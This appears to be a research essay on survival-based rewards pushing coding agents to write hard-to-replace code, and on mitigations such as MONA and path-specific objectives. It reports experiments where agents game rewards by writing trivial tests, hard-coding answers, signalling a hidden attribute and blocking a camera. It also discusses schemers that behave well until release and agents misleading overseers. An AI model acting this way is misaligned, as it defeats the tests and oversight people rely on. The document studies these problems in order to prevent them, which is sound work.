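Suppose training compares each module's reward with the average of the three. Under the ordinary reward, the bundle and the better function each score 0.07 above average. With c held at 1, the bundle and the plain function each score 0.07 below average, and the better function scores 0.13 above it.

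The company doesn't have to get c exactly right. If it assumed a cost of 2 for every module, the scores would be 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, so the bundle would still earn nothing extra. But if the agent's choices can affect the assumed cost, the incentive comes back.

### Estimating survival at the old cost

It is much harder to know what maintainers would have done at that cost. In the earlier example, the maintainer turned down a rival worth 8 because replacing the bundle cost 3, but would have adopted it at a cost of 1. So the path-specific score should be 0, even though the bundle is still in use.

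Working this out requires estimating the rival's value and judging whether the maintainer rejected it because of the work involved. Some rivals leave no record because the bundle discouraged people from writing them.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one time step, although a simulation can. In a simulated company, the developer could charge maintainers a flat 1 for every switch, however much work it involved. Doing this with real maintainers would be wasteful, because they would adopt the rival worth 8 and the company would pay 3 for an improvement of 2.

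The paper suggests three ways to set the delicate variable. The developer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. A new module has no current replacement cost to freeze, so the company could instead have an agent trained only to pass tests write the same module, then measure how hard that version is to replace.

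Estimation errors would leave some of the incentive in place. If the company notices only half of the bundle's extra cost, it will score the bundle at 0.8, as if c were 2. As with a coupling penalty, training would favour whatever the company tends to miss.

The paper's main experiment uses the news simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. It treats readers' interests as delicate but lets recommenders build readers' loyalty. The researchers applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. Readers' interests then changed less, accuracy fell little, and training time rose by less than 15%. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually led to more of it.

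Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the system is also "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to have bad side effects. Codebases don't look very stable, since agents already write hard-to-replace code without a survival reward. A path-specific objective would stop rewarding an agent for making the bundle hard to replace, but it wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so through carelessness.

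### Using an overseer's foresight

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward by combining steps that wouldn't earn it separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

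r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA instead chooses action a in state s to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can research the question for weeks, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

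In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from optimisation. The agent can learn to prepare for the future, but training rewards only the preparations that the overseer expects to be useful. The paper proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and score, but not later states or rewards. The current score includes the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

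In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the code. Another copy of the model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore write very easy tests in the first step to get a higher score in the second.

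The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also let the score for the code reinforce the tests the agent had written before it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests.

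### One commit under each method

Suppose the agent commits the date module in March and reviews a colleague's rival module in June. In September, the company awards up to 10 points for the survival of the agent's module. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use those points to reinforce both the March commit and a June decision to reject the rival.

Under MONA, an overseer reads the commit in March and scores it by estimating its future value to the company. The overseer scores the June review separately, based on how good a review it was. Neither score depends on whether the module is still there in September.

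All three versions of the module pass the tests, so they differ only in the remaining points:

| Method | Plain function | Bundle | Better plain function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on survival | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| MONA, overseer predicts value to the company | 6.45 | 6.05 | 8.05 |
| MONA, overseer considers only today's needs | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| MONA, overseer predicts survival | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

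An overseer who accurately predicts the code's value to the company solves the problem. One who considers only today's needs removes the incentive to write the bundle, but also the incentive to prepare for British dates. One who predicts the code's survival fully restores the original incentive, and could do so unintentionally by approving code because it looks solid and permanent. The developer could reduce this risk by asking the overseer how easily the company could replace the module if it later wanted to.

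MONA is weaker against entrenchment that takes only one step, such as writing the bundle in a single commit. In the coding experiment, some agents cheated in one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty kept this from being the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. An overseer could probably judge a 100-line date module, but might miss a private convention in a 5,000-line change.

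MONA also gives up any benefit the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues compare such benefits to AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move in a 2016 Go match that looked like a mistake to top players at first. A date module that looked odd in March would get no extra credit for later turning out to be easy to extend.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

A developer might try to improve the overseer by training it on which code lasted. The blog post rules out approval scores derived from outcomes, and another experiment in the paper shows why this matters.

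An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. Nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Training with MONA didn't, and the agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality. But the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model then made from the summary.

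A prediction market could cause a similar problem for the date module, even with very accurate traders. If they bet on whether the module will still be in use next year, they should price the bundle at 90%. An agent that earned approval based on that price would learn to write bundles.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from a learned model in a small grid game from the original MONA paper. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes for twice the reward.

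Heath did not repeat the original researchers' full training but confirmed from their data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With perfect approval, the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced perfect approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best reported run also never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

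That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath tried most settings only once. The agent may not have learned much, and an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. So it is still unclear whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful, even in this simple game.

More encouragingly, Farquhar and colleagues found in the original paper that MONA can remove an existing habit. They started with an agent that always cheated in the grid game and trained it to do the task properly using MONA with perfect approval. This matters for coding agents because they already write some bundles before any survival training.

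The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because it could reduce performance and developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has since listed MONA among ways to address deception by agents. The AI safety organisation MIRI reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents now often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to tests. Such cheating strengthens the case for trying new training methods, but MONA does little to prevent hard-coded answers when an agent can write them in one step.

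### Choosing between finished models

A company that ships whichever version's code lasts longest brings the incentive back, even if training removed it completely. Suppose the company trains two versions of an agent with MONA. One always writes the plain function, while the other happens to write the bundle half the time. The first version's modules survive 70% of the time and the second's survive 80%, so the company ships the second.

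*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that scoring steps instead of outcomes does not make selection less favourable to schemers, which seek influence in order to pursue some other goal. A scheming coding agent could write whatever the overseer likes during training and start entrenching its code after release.

A path-specific score could help choose between ordinary versions of the coding agent, since Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used theirs to choose which recommenders to copy. With c held at 1, both versions would score 0.7. The score wouldn't catch a schemer that wrote plain functions until its release.

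### Shortening the reward window

A shorter window requires no overseer and no estimate of what maintainers would have done, but it weakens the reward for improving code as well as the reward for entrenching it. In the simple model, both rewards fall by the same proportion because both depend on a rival appearing within the window.

Real windows may work somewhat better, because some faults show up before anyone proposes a replacement. Within a week, the company could find out that the date module crashes on real invoices, while few other files depend on it. But a week is too short to show much about how well the code adapts, such as whether the module can handle British dates, and learning that was the main reason to wait.

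The closest evidence comes from the grid game, where Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the training took into account. Looking further ahead made cheating more common. But when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. A repository might also have such an intermediate horizon, but its length would depend on how soon faults and rivals usually appear.

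Code earns no reward for surviving past a fixed cutoff. If the company instead discounts later survival but never stops counting it, code that is hard to replace will still earn slightly more.

A developer could combine a one-week window with an overseer's estimate of long-term value, then use later outcomes to check the estimates. But if the developer keeps replacing the overseer until its scores match which code survived, the agent is again indirectly rewarded for survival. Replacement trials would be a better check, because a good overseer should give lower scores to code that independent agents find needlessly hard to replace.

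## What entrenched code would cost in human control

A company can own its code without controlling it. Control means that people can understand the code, change it, remove it, and hand it to another person or model. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats digital sovereignty similarly, as the ability to understand and assess important systems and change them when necessary. People can meet this standard without writing the code themselves or approving every step an agent takes, but they must be able to reverse a decision.

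The bundled date module would make all four harder. To understand it, an engineer has to learn what its format numbers mean. Changing how it reads British dates means checking the assumptions in forty other files, and removing it takes two weeks instead of an afternoon. Handing it over is harder if only the agent that wrote it, or that agent's successor, knows its conventions.

A team can have some of these abilities without others. It may understand the module perfectly and still be unable to remove it, because a customer's software relies on format 7. If nobody understands a module but anyone could replace it in an hour, the lack of understanding does little harm. A team can fall back on replacing code when the other kinds of control fail, and entrenchment takes away that option.

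### Who changes agents' code now

People still seem to make most of the later changes to code that agents wrote. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories. People made 83% of the later commits to those files, compared with 93% for similar files that people had created. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, or 83.7% if commits whose messages credit an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's.

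When agents did modify agent-written code, the code was usually their own. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified its code. Copilot made 151 of the 166 agent commits that modified code from the other four agents, a group that includes Copilot itself, and 143 of those changed its own lines. A team that uses only one agent will naturally send it back to its own code, so these counts don't show an author-specific advantage. Some of the agents' changes to their own code also just finished the original piece of work, including 14 of 20 sampled commits for Devin and 6 of 20 for Copilot.

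Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, appear to contradict this. They verified 263 cases in which a pull request fixed a fault in an agent's merged work within 30 days. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes, people opened 27.4%, and a different agent opened 3.0%.

The studies probably differ mainly because they count different things. Only 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests received a verified fix within a month, so fixes are a small part of what happens to the code. When Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of follow-up pull request over the same period, agents made 25.5% of those that modified Devin's code and 13.3% of those that modified the other agents' code. They suspect the narrower focus on fixes explains the conflict, but they can't confirm this with their data.

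Codex may explain some of the rest. Nearly half of the verified fixes were to code Codex wrote, and its commits usually appear under the developer's name, so a study that classifies commits by author can count them as human work. Sawada and colleagues excluded Codex for this reason.

None of these studies measures control directly. When an agent wrote a fix, a person may have decided on it and asked for it. A high human share of commits also doesn't show how many changes people wanted to make but gave up on. Agent-created files received about half as many commits as human-created ones in their first month, and Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may be avoiding code they find hard to understand. The files might also be stable or unused. All the agent code in these studies dates from before August 2025, and agents may well do more of the maintenance now.

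Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise a problem that could grow as agents do more of the programming. When a programmer leaves a human team, colleagues who have worked on the same code can take it over. But if an agent writes a module and makes all the fixes, and its provider then discontinues the model, the company may have nobody who has worked on the module.

### Do people still understand the code?

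Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs, which can work on one task while waiting for another. Each engineer used Trio to build two features, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Engineers with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

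Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged at least 65%. But each group had two to seven people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may already have been better learners who asked better questions.

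The trial suggests that letting AI write code is poor preparation for finding the faults in it. It is much weaker evidence about maintenance. Participants took the quiz straight after the task and didn't have to return to the code months later. The library was new to all of them, whereas a maintainer who has worked on an invoicing system for years already knows most of what matters. The assistant answered requests in a sidebar and didn't work through the project by itself. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect on learning, but the trial didn't include one.

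*Echoes of AI* (2025) addresses maintenance more directly. Developers working without AI extended code that other people had written, some of it with AI help. There was no clear evidence that the AI-assisted code was more efficient to extend, and any speed advantage was small and unreliable. So the AI-assisted code was apparently no great burden for a newcomer. But the people who wrote it used assistants rather than handing whole tasks to agents, and the assistants were not rewarded for code that lasted.

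One trial measures how much people learn when AI helps them, and the other measures how well someone else can work with the resulting code. Entrenchment would make that code harder for others to work with, just as fewer people learn the skills to do it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automating junior work also reduces the future supply of experts, because people learn to check difficult work by first doing routine work. Their prediction comes from an economic model, but the debugging scores are consistent with it.

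### If rewriting becomes almost free

Perhaps none of this will matter, because agents are making code so easy to rewrite that they would gain very little by entrenching it. If an agent can replace the bundle, edit all forty files and run every test in an hour, it hardly matters that a person would need two weeks. Nobody has to understand the old module either, provided they can say what the new one should do.

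Rewriting has become faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate twelve commercial products, including Photoshop and Excel. Its contributors, working largely with agents, produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The cost of reaching a fixed score on one coding benchmark also fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months.

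But implementation is only part of the cost of building software. Malo and colleagues also count verification, migration, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. Better agents may make implementation cheaper, but it is an open question whether they also reduce the costs of verification, maintenance and failure. In the Craft suite's own roadmaps, the median program is rated 50% ready for real work, though the project was less than two weeks old.

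The earlier model shows why this matters. The plain function and the bundle are both worth 6, with replacement costs of 1 and 3. Suppose agents make labour 90% cheaper. The table compares what happens if the bundle's whole replacement cost is labour with what happens if one unit of it comes from something else, such as converting stored invoices:

| | Replacement cost: plain function / bundle | Bundle's survival advantage | Owner's loss from the bundle |
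|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 / 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cheap labour, all of the cost is labour | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Cheap labour, one unit is not labour | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

If the cost of switching is all labour, the optimists are right and entrenchment matters little. If one unit of that cost is not labour, the agent's gain falls by nearly half, but the owner loses almost as much as before. This is because cheap labour makes the ability to switch more valuable, and the bundle removes much of that value.

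Easier rewriting should also bring more rivals. If the chance of a rival appearing within the reward window rose from 10% to 50%, the bundle's average advantage in the last case would rise from 0.02 to 0.055. The survival reward would then favour the bundle more strongly, even though the bundle would be easier to replace.

### Where labour isn't the main cost

Stored data and outside users are the clearest cases. Cheap labour can't recover information that the old module never saved, and it can't make a customer stop relying on format 7.

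Undocumented behaviour is a less certain case. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) lists migrating old systems among agents' weaknesses, because nobody has written down all the dependencies and business rules. Agents have improved a lot since that assessment in early 2026. Comparing the old and new modules on real invoices would also reveal many differences, but somebody would still have to know which were mistakes.

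The risk of an outage also slows replacement. Klotz notes that companies often allow only a handful of major changes a year to their core systems. Someone who wants to replace a module in the tax reports may therefore wait months for a slot, however quickly an agent writes the code. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while verification is limited by human time. They add that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because models share blind spots. Their argument seems too pessimistic for dates, since a program can check millions of them against known answers. It is more convincing for the tax rules, where the hard part is deciding what the right answer should be.

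Companies don't seem to switch from buying software to building it as soon as building gets cheaper. In a survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Yet packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. These figures are about buying software, and companies may find it easier to replace a module they own. Klotz expects agents to change the choice between building and buying most for simple internal tools and hardly at all for mission-critical systems. If replacing code follows the same pattern, cheaper rewriting will do little to protect companies from entrenched code in the systems that matter most to them.

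### Owning the code but depending on the model

A company that builds its own software with agents depends on a model provider instead of a software vendor. Klotz considers this a good trade, because several providers offer comparable models and the company can take its code to any of them. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* is less optimistic and warns of "software production lock-in", in which a company's workflows, tests and accumulated knowledge fit one model so closely that changing providers becomes expensive.

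Klotz's argument assumes that other models can work on the code about as well as the one that wrote it. If the family of models that wrote the date module handled it much better than the rest, its provider could raise prices or retire a model and leave the company with poor alternatives, even though the company could legally take the module anywhere. A survival reward might favour this kind of code if the same family also reviewed rival modules, since it would find its own conventions easier to follow.

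There is little evidence that this is happening. Pan and colleagues found no general advantage for agents working on their own earlier code. A company can check for it by regularly giving real maintenance work to another provider's model, which would also give that model some experience of the codebase before the company needs to rely on it.

### Small obstacles and agents that seek power

A date module that is tedious to replace is much less of a threat to human control than an agent that tries to stop people from replacing it. The module doesn't react to attempts to remove it, so if the company spends two weeks on the job, the module will be gone. An agent seeking to keep its influence could respond by adding new dependencies or hiding another copy, so a plan that works for careless code could fail against the agent. Companies have also lived with awkward code for decades, and the harm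 has mostly been expense and delay.

Small obstacles add up, though. Replacing two hundred modules at two weeks each would take one engineer about eight years. Each decision to put off the work may be sensible, since working around the date module takes a day, but every workaround gives the next engineer more to undo. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a similar problem among people who rely on AI, where choices that suit each person can lower the whole group's standards without anyone intending it. Hila argues that institutions can prevent this by setting common rules. A company might, for example, require its teams to replace the worst modules before adding to them.

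The harm is greatest when a company has to undo a decision quickly. Suppose it learns that a model it has used for two years sometimes plants security flaws, and it wants to remove all of that model's code by Friday. If the code takes months to replace, the company will miss the deadline whether the model entrenched it on purpose or learned the habit in training. Even if a survival reward produced only unplanned obstacles to removing code, those obstacles could still protect the work of a model with worse intentions.
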